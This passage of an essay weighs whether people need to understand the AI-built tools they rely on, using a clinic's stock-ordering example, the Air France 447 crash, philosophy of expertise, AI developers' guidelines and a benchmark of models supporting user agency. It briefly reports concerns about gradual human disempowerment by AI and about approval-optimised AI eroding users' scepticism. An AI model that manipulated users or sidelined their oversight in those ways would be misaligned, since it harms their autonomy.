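Here the right-hand side is 350 pounds and the losses differ by 16,000 pounds, so the threshold is about 2.2% a month, or one serious failure every 46 months. If serious failures happen more often than that, the clinic should choose the sheet. A clinic that could not survive a 20,000-pound loss should choose it at somewhat lower failure rates too, for the same reason that people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back in claims.

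The calculation depends on the assumption that both tools fail equally often. If the sheet failed twice as often as the model, the clinic should choose the sheet only if the model failed more than once in 34 months. If the sheet failed five times as often, it would never save the clinic money, because five failures at 4,000 pounds cost as much as one at 20,000. But a simple sheet has fewer parts that can go wrong, and if it failed half as often as the model, the threshold would move to one model failure in about 51 months.

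More reliable AI weakens the case for understanding as a safeguard. If the clinic could expect one failure in ten years, understanding would save it an average of 133 pounds a month but still cost 350. By Bainbridge's last irony, a manager who almost never deals with a failure also needs more deliberate practice, so *c* rises as *p* falls. It makes sense to keep paying for that practice in aviation, where a failure can kill hundreds of people, but for a clinic's glove orders it would make more sense to stop relying on the manager as the safeguard.

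But the clinic would have trouble finding out how reliable its tool is. A tool that fails once in 46 months on average has a 77% chance of running for its first year without failing. The clinic would need more than eleven years without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the threshold. A supplier with hundreds of customers could collect the same evidence within a month if the customers' failures were independent.

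Failures at different clinics are often not independent, which strengthens the case for understanding. If a thousand clinics use the same model and the same change in product codes makes it fail, they all need couriers and spare stock in the same week. Suppose the cost of a failure rises to 60,000 pounds for a clinic where nobody understands the tool and to 10,000 for one where somebody does. The failure rate at which understanding pays for itself then falls to 0.7% a month, or one failure in about twelve years. A clinic that can manage alone also leaves more couriers for the others. It has no financial reason to count that benefit, so clinics deciding separately will probably spend too little on understanding.

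In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. They needed access to the machines and a short set of instructions, but few would have needed to know why the update had failed. So even when one fault disables many computers, operating knowledge may be enough, as long as someone else has found the cause.

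### Dependence and power

A tool that never fails can still leave its user dependent on whoever supplies it. Suppose the clinic would waste 20% of its supply budget, or 2,000 pounds a month, with no ordering system. It wastes 800 pounds with the sheet and 500 with the model. While somebody can still run the sheet, a supplier cannot charge much more than 300 pounds a month for the model, because the clinic would switch back. Once everyone has forgotten how to run the sheet, the supplier could charge up to 1,500. The clinic therefore benefits from knowing how to use the sheet even in years when it doesn't use it.

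Competition can provide the same protection. If three companies sell good ordering models, none of them can charge 1,500 pounds, and an AI assistant can write a new six-rule sheet in minutes. Both protections are weaker if the clinic gets its assistant from the company that sells it the model, or if that company holds the only copy of the past orders.

The right-to-repair movement started from a similar complaint. Diagnosing many faults in modern tractors requires the manufacturer's software, and farmers have campaigned for access to it. A Colorado law passed in 2023 requires makers of farm equipment to supply owners and independent repairers with the parts, software and manuals they need. Most farmers with a broken control unit will still take it to a mechanic, but they can choose which one. The law gives people outside the manufacturer a chance to understand the machine. A similar law for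 learned models might entitle the clinic to the model and its training data, so that another company could retrain it. That would deal with concealment but would not make the model easier to understand.

In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned that, without sustained effort, people may come to rely on AI systems "that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). They think time may be running out to keep AI intelligible. According to Pettersen, they also fear that AI systems will learn what drives people's preferences, including fear and the need to belong, while people find the systems harder and harder to follow. Systems optimised for engagement or approval might then gradually wear down their users' scepticism.

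Their subject is the AI systems themselves, not the tools these systems make, but the user of a readable sheet has less to take on trust. If an assistant had a hidden tendency to favour one brand of gloves, the manager could check whether any rule in the sheet mentioned brands. With the learned model, she would have to infer the bias from months of orders.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues took the concern about power furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition will push each firm or state to replace people even if its leaders would prefer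 not to, and losses in one area will weaken people's influence in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape the laws meant to protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible.

The argument is plausible as a description of incentives, but it supports readable tools only indirectly. The human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes mainly from being needed, and a person can fully understand an economy while having no part in it. Understanding would help people notice that they are losing influence and object in time. But the clinic's choice of ordering tool would make no measurable difference, and even if every clinic chose the sheet, companies could still replace workers elsewhere.

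### Insurance without every user's understanding

Airline passengers cannot fly the aircraft or explain how it works. They rely on certification, maintenance, duplicate systems and accident investigators, which have made flying very safe. People who doubt that users need to understand AI tools argue that these tools can be made safe in the same way. Bainbridge accepted part of this argument. She wanted systems to shut down automatically where doing so was simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

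At the clinic, a reserve of essential supplies and an alarm for low stock might provide most of the protection that the manager does. Suppose they cost 100 pounds a month and reduce the cost of a failure to 6,000 pounds, even though nobody understands the model. The clinic could instead follow Bainbridge's suggestion about hands-on practice by using the model for three of every four weekly orders and the sheet for the fourth. It would give up a quarter of the model's savings, or 75 pounds a month, and spend the same 50 pounds on upkeep. The table compares these options with using the model alone and assumes monthly practice is enough to keep the manager competent.

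| Safeguard | Monthly cost | Cost of a failure | Pays if failures are more frequent than | Net monthly benefit at one failure in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet for every order | £350 | £4,000 | one in 46 months | £50 |
| Model, with one order in four from the sheet | £125 | £4,000 | one in 128 months | £275 |
| Model, with a stock reserve and alarm | £100 | £6,000 | one in 140 months | £250 |

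On these invented figures, the insurance argument supports keeping a readable tool as a backup, and staying in practice with it, much more than using it for everything. The reserve does almost as well and requires no understanding. However, it would do worse if a failure outlasted it, and it would not protect against a supplier raising its prices.

Flight 447 also shows how institutional safeguards can fail. Airbus and Air France knew that ice could block the probes and had begun to fit a different model. Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. EASA had reviewed earlier incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory. BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had considered the risk under control because pilots had a procedure for it, although crews had repeatedly failed to use it. Inspectors were unlikely to find the problem, since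 French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights.

Everyone involved had assumed that the pilots would work out what was happening. A safeguard that depends on users' understanding is dangerous if nobody checks that they understand. Better probes would have protected the passengers whatever the crew knew. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them solely culpable, overturning a 2023 acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies have repeatedly denied the charges, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) expected the legal battle to continue.

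Institutions still need some people who understand the tools. BEA's investigators could explain the crash because they recovered the flight recorders and had engineers who could interpret the data. For an ordinary tool such as the clinic's, a few specialists at the supplier and an independent tester may be enough, as long as they can examine the model and have a reason to report what they find. If AI systems take over the testing as well, and the specialists merely approve the results, they will be like Bainbridge's operators, responsible for checking decisions they can no longer follow.

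## The view that people need not understand what serves them well

Most people who benefit from vaccines, clean water and safe flights could not explain how they work, and some thinkers regard this as an achievement. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the best-known statement of this view in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He attacked the common advice that people should think about what they are doing, and wrote that civilization advances by increasing the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". In the same passage, reproduced by Today in Science History, he compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments.

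Whitehead was writing about mathematical notation. The reading notes in *Shelves of Technical Books* include his remark that good notation spares the brain unnecessary work and frees it for harder problems. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 in columns can get 1,692 without considering why the method works. Later readers have applied Whitehead's sentence more widely, and *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) credits it with foretelling automation. But mathematicians can prove that column multiplication always gives the right answer, and a pupil who has forgotten the reason can look it up. His example supports using a method without thinking about it when somebody already understands it, so it is not enough to justify relying on the clinic's learned model.

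### What people know about bicycles

People already use most things without understanding them, and tend not to notice. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After trying to explain the items, they rated their understanding lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. People overestimated themselves less about film plots, facts such as capital cities, and procedures such as cooking pasta.

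One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a tool with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

However, a fall in self-ratings doesn't measure what people know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered studies that trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Some of the fall may therefore be a general loss of confidence.

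In *The science of cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's knowledge of bicycles. She asked them to complete a sketch of a bicycle by adding the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame, and then to pick the correct version of each from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would stop a bicycle from working properly. Many people, for example, ran the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

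| Group | Number of people | Made a drawing error | Chose a wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The hint did not help. Lawson attributes most of that group's higher error rate to its larger share of women, who made more errors than men in all three main experiments. Nearly all the participants who seldom or never cycled had learned to ride, so they had managed without a correct mental picture of a bicycle.

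This supports the view that knowing how to operate a tool is often enough. But the people who could look at a real bicycle did much better than those working from memory. Although most riders never study how a bicycle works, its parts are visible, so they can see where the chain goes when it comes off. Lawson's results do not show that people would cope as well with a sealed machine, and the clinic's manager has nothing comparable to look at inside the learned model.

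Keil has since drawn an optimistic conclusion from such findings. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes that scientists' understanding may be nearly as patchy as everyone else's, yet science succeeds because scientists draw on what others understand. According to *Running on Empty?*, lay people get by in a similar way, with a rough sense of what causes what and some ability to judge experts. That works less well if people mistake an expert's knowledge for their own, as Sloman and Rabb's volunteers did to a small degree. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that the mistake will grow as AI makes answers easier to get.

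### Relying on people who know

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is rational to rely on people who know more. He listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine investigating any one of them, but not all of them. Suppose a doctor has evidence that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient lacks that evidence and might not understand it. On Hardwig's account, it is still rational for her to believe the doctor, because she has good reason to think that the doctor has made the necessary inquiries.

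He then argued that thinking for oneself can be less rational than deferring. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. The patient can raise objections, but only someone with medical training can judge whether they are good, so she should not read up on her condition and then diagnose herself.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual does. In *On epistemic dependence*, Shevchenko (2024) warns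 that uncritically accepting such dependence can separate knowledge from understanding.

Hardwig accepted that people may refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of being biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions mattered more for lay people than for fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. The clinic's manager would have grounds for suspicion if the company behind her ordering model also sold gloves.

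He also held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The clinic trusts its refrigerator technician, who trusts a manufacturer whose engineers know how the compressor works. But if the manager asks why the learned model has ordered 400 boxes of gloves, there may be no one who knows, even among the supplier's engineers. The supplier could still have evidence that the model wastes only 5% of the budget at hundreds of clinics, which would show how well it works without explaining this order. Anyone who thinks the clinic can do without comprehension has to show that a good record is enough.

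### Time and access

Hardwig's remark that life is too short to check everything has more force when an assistant can make a new tool in minutes. On the earlier figures, the manager needs about two hours a month to keep up her understanding of one ordering tool. If the clinic had twenty such tools for rotas, invoices, reminders and so on, she would need 40 hours a month, about one working week in four. She would have to take that time from work that patients might value much more. But Hardwig said that he chose where to be intellectually independent, and the manager could choose to understand only the two or three tools whose failure would do the most damage.

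Some people could not understand what serves them well, however long they tried. Hardwig described his own "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" and doubted that he could ever master the evidence for relativity. Someone who receives a hospital letter in a language they don't speak can get a machine translation at once. They could instead use a grammar and a dictionary, whose workings they can follow, but learning to use them well might take years.

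Suppose a market trader who struggles with percentages asks an assistant how much fruit to buy. He can use a learned model that gives a number of boxes as easily as an accountant can. If the assistant gives him a readable sheet instead, and following it wastes more fruit, he loses money and still does not understand how the amount was worked out. A rule that always favoured readable tools would mainly benefit people who already had the education to read them.

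This is a strong objection to expecting every user to understand every tool. But the trader's daughter might read the sheet and find a mistake in it, whereas neither of them could read the model. A dishonest supplier can also more easily exploit people who can't check a tool themselves. The trader may therefore benefit from a readable tool even if he never reads it. Whether that benefit is worth the wasted fruit depends on how much is wasted and whether he has anyone to ask.

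### The extended mind

Andy Clark, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, offers a more radical reply to people who fear that tools will do their thinking for them. In 1998 he and David Chalmers proposed that a mind can include things outside the body. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes their best-known example. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down what he wants to remember. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

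Inga does not know how her neurons store the address, and nobody thinks she needs to know before she trusts her memory. If an AI tool can become part of a person's mind as the notebook does, then failing to understand the tool seems no worse than failing to understand the brain. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI. He counts outside information as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with the knowledge in the brain.

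Clark's advice about generative AI is more cautious. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, reports that Clark considers extending the mind neither good nor bad in itself. He worries that people will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes online services unavailable. He also wants them to think about a subject before they consult an AI system, and to treat the system like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". Few people treat their own memory this way, so the comparison with Inga's neurons can't justify trusting an AI tool as she trusts her memory.

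Otto also wrote the notebook himself. Clark and Chalmers noted that he had consciously accepted each entry at some point, although they were unsure whether this was essential. The clinic's manager has not accepted anything inside the learned model in this way. In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition for trusting AI as part of one's mind. Otto can correct his notebook with a pencil, but the manager would need a specialist to retrain the model. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) accept the extended-mind approach, but they warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* that generative AI may reduce students' own thinking.

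### AI as another layer of abstraction

Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, describes AI in *From Typewriters to Transformers* as the next layer of abstraction, meaning that it lets people use what lies beneath it without knowing the details. When he went to college in 1983, he was among the first computer science students there who did not have to take physics or electrical engineering. Some people argued that these students would never truly understand computers, and Sinofsky thinks history has proved them wrong. He compares critics of AI to someone who claims that a carpenter with a nail gun no longer understands roofing.

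Sinofsky admits that people lose something with each layer. Teachers worried that typewriters would make pupils forget how to write by hand, and by college he could barely write in cursive. He thinks the loss was worth it because people could do far more with the new tools.

But programmers who skipped electrical engineering could rely on engineers who understood the chips, and on the chips to do arithmetic the same way every time. When a chip went wrong, someone could usually find out why. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong. Intel's engineers traced the fault to a few entries missing from a table on the chip, so they could work out which divisions it affected and correct the design. If the clinic's learned model over-orders after public holidays, its engineers can retrain and retest it, but they may never find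 a specific cause like the missing table entries.

A reader who commented on Sinofsky's essay similarly objected that typewriters are reliable and AI is not, and that people will end up with software nobody can fix because nobody ever knew how it worked. The reader expected that people would still be able to rebuild it, and an assistant makes rebuilding much easier.

The objection is weaker for ordinary programs that an assistant writes. Such a program normally works the same way from one day to the next, and a programmer can read it even if nobody has yet. A fixed learned model also gives the same answer to the same figures, but a small change in the figures may alter the order in a way that nobody could have predicted. A specialist who knows how the model was built may therefore be no better than the manager at foreseeing its mistakes.

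### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

If no specialist can explain a tool, people need some other reason to trust it. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that careful testing provides one, and that medicine has long relied on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. London cites Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

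Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group.

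London added that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say how she weighed them, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Researchers can at least measure a computer model's accuracy and improve it. He concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. His conclusion assumes that simpler models are less accurate, which is a separate factual question.

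He wanted regulators to limit each opaque system to tasks for which tests had shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also thought developers should look for the circumstances in which a system fails, and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals, in his view, should keep auditing it as medical practice changes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the wider debate and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

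London also confined his argument to fields where people know little about causes. He accepted that structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, because they have detailed models of loads and materials. The clinic's stockroom is more like the bridge than like lithium, because the staff know why gloves run out and why test kits expire, and the six rules use that knowledge. When the manager asks for the reasons behind an order, she is asking for something people can know.

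### Where testing stops

London discussed a case that critics of opaque models often cite. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network had predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than other models, but had rated patients with asthma at lower risk than the general population. Doctors usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the effect of asthma.

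London replied that the network had correctly predicted who was likely to die given the usual care, which was a different question. He argued that people should test a model for the decision they intend to make with it. He also warned that readable models can mislead because people mistake plausible associations for causes.

He was right about the source of the error, but somebody still had to notice it. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed that it was accurate. Caruana's group became suspicious because a readable model trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. A trial with new patients might also have exposed the problem, but possibly only after a hospital had sent some asthmatics home.

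High overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare condition. If the tool is wrong for all 100 but correct for 96% of the other patients, its overall accuracy is still 95%. Testers can find the failure by checking the group with the rare condition separately, but they have to think of doing so, which is easier if they know what the tool takes into account.

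Test results also go out of date. An old lithium trial can still guide a doctor because the drug stays the same and human bodies change slowly, but clinics and their suppliers can change within weeks. In spring 2020, demand for gloves and masks rose far beyond anything in most clinics' records. An ordering model with an excellent record up to that February would have had little basis for its orders in March. The six-rule sheet would have failed too, but the manager could have seen that its allowance for winter was far too small and that it assumed suppliers would deliver. With the model, she would have had to recognise that conditions were too unusual for it and order by hand. Even someone who didn't understand how the model worked would have recognised this in a pandemic, but a change in product codes is much easier to miss.

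London's proposals suit a product that many hospitals buy, but an assistant may make a tool for one clinic in an afternoon, and nobody is likely to run a trial of it. The manager could compare the learned model's orders with the sheet's. Suppose the monthly difference in waste between them has a standard deviation of four percentage points. After *n* months, the standard error of the average difference is 4/√*n* points, so an average advantage of three points exceeds twice its standard error after eight months. The clinic could learn within a year whether the model usually orders better. On the earlier figures, it would need more than eleven years of trouble-free orders to be confident that serious failures were rare enough, and would have to restart the count whenever the assistant rewrote the tool.

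## The view that the user should decide

On the fourth view, the clinic's manager should decide for herself whether being able to understand her own orders is worth 300 pounds a month. She might learn from eight months of records which tool wastes less money, but they can't settle this question. The assistant should build the tool she wants or, if she has never thought about it, the one she would want after considering the relevant facts. It should not insist on a readable tool or assume that she has no use for one.

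This second standard, reflective endorsement, resembles a distinction the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in 1971 between wanting something and wanting to want it. One of his examples was an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't. A student who asks an assistant to write her program may want the program tonight but wish she were learning to write it herself. An assistant that responded only to her desire for the program would serve her badly. A dentist who asks for a booking page probably doesn't wish he were learning to build it.

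### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic includes the test in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Askell and Carlsmith accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, might not want to learn how to write it. They make an exception if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. For instance, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

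The constitution, as it stood in May 2026, also allows people to depend on sources they cannot check, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability. This is close to Hardwig's view of experts. At the clinic, the manager would need good grounds for trusting the learned model, and would have to stop trusting it after a run of bad orders. She would need to know something about the model's limits, but would not need to understand how it calculates an order.

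Other passages limit how far Claude may hold back a better tool. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's decisions about matters within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. They also rule out deliberately giving a worse answer while implying it is the best Claude can do. Claude could therefore recommend the six-rule sheet to the manager, but it could not give her the sheet and let her believe that 8% waste was the lowest Claude could achieve.

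OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The manager's request for "something to handle our orders" is a small example of such a situation.

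Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That could include understanding an ordering tool, but it could equally mean understanding a lease or a diagnosis. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added this guidance as a default, and that users and developers can change most defaults. So if a manager tells the model to skip the explanations, it should normally do so.

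OpenAI also warns its models against presuming too much about what users want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. An assistant that expected the manager to regret choosing the learned model could therefore explain why, but that expectation would not justify building the sheet instead.

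Anthropic's test depends on what a person *would* endorse, which Claude has to judge, while OpenAI puts more weight on what the person actually decides. The difference probably matters little when the assistant can ask, since Anthropic also wants Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It matters more when an assistant works for hours without supervision and has to guess.

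Neither company requires users to understand their tools. OpenAI does want its model to keep its actions legible so that people can oversee and correct it, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses the hope that more people will be able to understand AI and help shape it. Both aims concern the AI system, so OpenAI could achieve them even at a clinic where nobody can understand the glove orders. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The choice between the sheet and the model is a difficult case because neither tool is harmful or deceptive and the manager might reasonably want either.

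Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and both companies admit that their models fall short of it.

### What people say they want

Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. Participants liked interpretable AI across many uses, whether the system was more or less accurate and whether it advised people or acted alone. They rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they favoured accuracy, most strongly in those same cases.

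People answering a survey question have a minute or two to think. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues came closer to testing what people endorse on reflection in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). They convened two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems, the more accurate of which were less able to explain their decisions. They then voted on which system they preferred in each of four situations, two in healthcare (diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients) and two outside it (shortlisting job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme).

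The jurors favoured accuracy in the healthcare cases, but in the others they valued explanations at least as much. Those who wanted accuracy said that wrong decisions affect people's lives and that accurate systems make services more efficient. Those who wanted explanations said that people could learn from them and do better next time, and that humans could more easily find and correct a biased system. A stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment quickly, and has less use for a reason than a rejected applicant who can act on it.

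The jurors' preference for readable tools changed with the tool's purpose, which counts against assuming either that people want readable tools whatever the trade-off or that they don't care. But there were only 36 jurors, so their votes are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how the British public would vote.

Both studies were about systems that make decisions affecting people, not tools that people run and repair themselves. Someone may not care how a hospital's scanner works and still want to understand the spreadsheet they use to pay their staff. Participants were also told how accurate each system was. The clinic's manager can't be sure of her model's accuracy, and she may want to understand the model partly because she doubts the 5% figure. Asking participants to take the accuracy for granted removes that reason.

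### What models did when users asked to learn

Leaving the choice to users works only if assistants do what users choose. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six behaviours they considered supportive of human agency. For each behaviour, one AI model wrote thousands of user messages, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another AI model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. Four of the behaviours bear on the choice of tools.

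| Behaviour | What the simulated user did | What earned a high mark | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage learning | Asked for guidance on a question without being told the answer | Background and guiding questions, but no answer | 33.5% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Left out crucial information | Asking for that information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Put an unusual value ahead of a benefit such as money | Accepting the value and acting on it | 42.1% |
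| Defer important decisions | Asked the model to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |

In one of the learning tests, a statistics student asked for help working out why adjusted R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits the data, kept falling as more variables were added. The student did not ask for a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks for suggesting that the student build a small dataset, add random variables and watch what happened, while Claude 3 Haiku got zero for explaining the answer outright. Across all the models, the typical reply gave a detailed explanation or a step-by-step procedure and then stated the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score on this behaviour, at 62.0%, and GPT-5 had the highest of OpenAI's models, at 42.9%.

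These users had said what they wanted, so the models only had to follow the request, not weigh convenience against hidden interests. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models so heavily to answer questions correctly that the models answer even when a user asks them not to. If so, a person who wants to keep their understanding will often have to resist the assistant's tendency to answer as well as their own habits.

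The test of value manipulation may be even closer to the clinic's situation. Its simulated users were willing to give up something conventional for odd things they cared about, such as palindromes. A manager who would pay 3,600 pounds a year to understand her stock orders also has a preference that many people would find odd, though less so. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this behaviour, averaging 25.1%. An assistant with that tendency might keep reminding her about the money.

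Models quickly got better at asking questions. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% and almost never asked for the missing information, but the four latest scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. An assistant that asks can find out whether the manager wants to understand her tool. But Askell and Carlsmith list asking more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults that make Claude annoying.

The scores are rough. The AI models that checked the marking agreed less about learning than about deferring decisions, and when 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they often disagreed with each other. Every test was one message in English and one reply. Most of the learning tests concerned coursework, and none measured whether anyone understood a tool afterwards. The developers have since replaced most of the tested models and also offer assistants designed for education. Sturgeon and colleagues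 advise against treating the scores as targets because some users will reasonably prefer an assistant that scores lower.

### Can people judge what they are giving up?

Even an assistant that followed every request faithfully could leave people with less understanding than they would have wanted. Breunig (2026), in *Using AI Without Losing Your Humanity*, describes losing good handwriting to typing and learning local geography less well because of Google Maps. Breunig is fine with the first loss and slightly less fine with the second. Breunig sometimes hesitates before handing a task to AI and wonders whether it would be all right to forget how to do it, then thinks that maybe it is okay "just this once". This is one person's account, but it matches Borgmann's worry about small choices that add up.

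By the time people look back on such choices, their preferences may have changed too. The sheet costs the clinic 350 pounds a month more than the model, including the manager's time. Suppose the manager has used the sheet for two years, likes knowing why each order looks as it does, and thinks this is worth 400 pounds a month to the clinic, so she keeps the sheet. Now suppose the assistant had set up the model two years ago instead. She has forgotten what it was like to follow the orders and would pay only 100 pounds a month to do so again, so she keeps the model. She has the same facts in both cases and approves of her arrangement after thinking it over. Reflective endorsement therefore supports whichever tool the assistant built first.

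In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, the political theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what people have. He distinguished them from preferences that change because people learn something. It is hard to tell which kind of change has occurred when a manager no longer misses the sheet. She may have lowered her standards to fit her situation, or she may have learned that following the orders never mattered much. Sinofsky does not seem to be fooling himself when he says he can live without cursive. An assistant could get better evidence by asking the manager, before she switches, what she would miss, and showing her the answer six months later.

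People who have never understood a tool are in a worse position to judge, because they have no memory of understanding it to compare with. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. On that principle, a manager who has only ever approved the model's orders is a poor judge of what she would gain from the sheet. Managers who have used both tools could give her useful advice, though those who now use the model may have adapted to it as well.

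She could also try the sheet herself. A two-month trial would cost the clinic about 700 pounds, and she would find out whether she liked being able to explain an order to a nurse. But understanding is worth most when something goes wrong, and at a rate of one serious failure in 46 months, there is only about a 4% chance of one during the trial. She would therefore learn a good deal about the pleasure of understanding, which matters to Borgmann's followers, but very little about its value as insurance against failures.

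Other people's choices cause a different problem, which would remain even if everyone judged their own interests perfectly. Suppose a thousand clinics use the same readable ordering sheet, and a hundred of their managers spend two hours a month keeping up with how it works. If the sheet develops a fault, each of these managers has a 5% chance of spotting it within a month and would then tell all the other managers. The chance that at least one of them spots it is more than 99%. If forty stop keeping up with the sheet because they have more useful things to do, the chance is still 95%, so each of the forty made a sensible choice. With twenty managers left, it is 64%, and with five it is 23%. With none, nobody will find the fault by reading the sheet.

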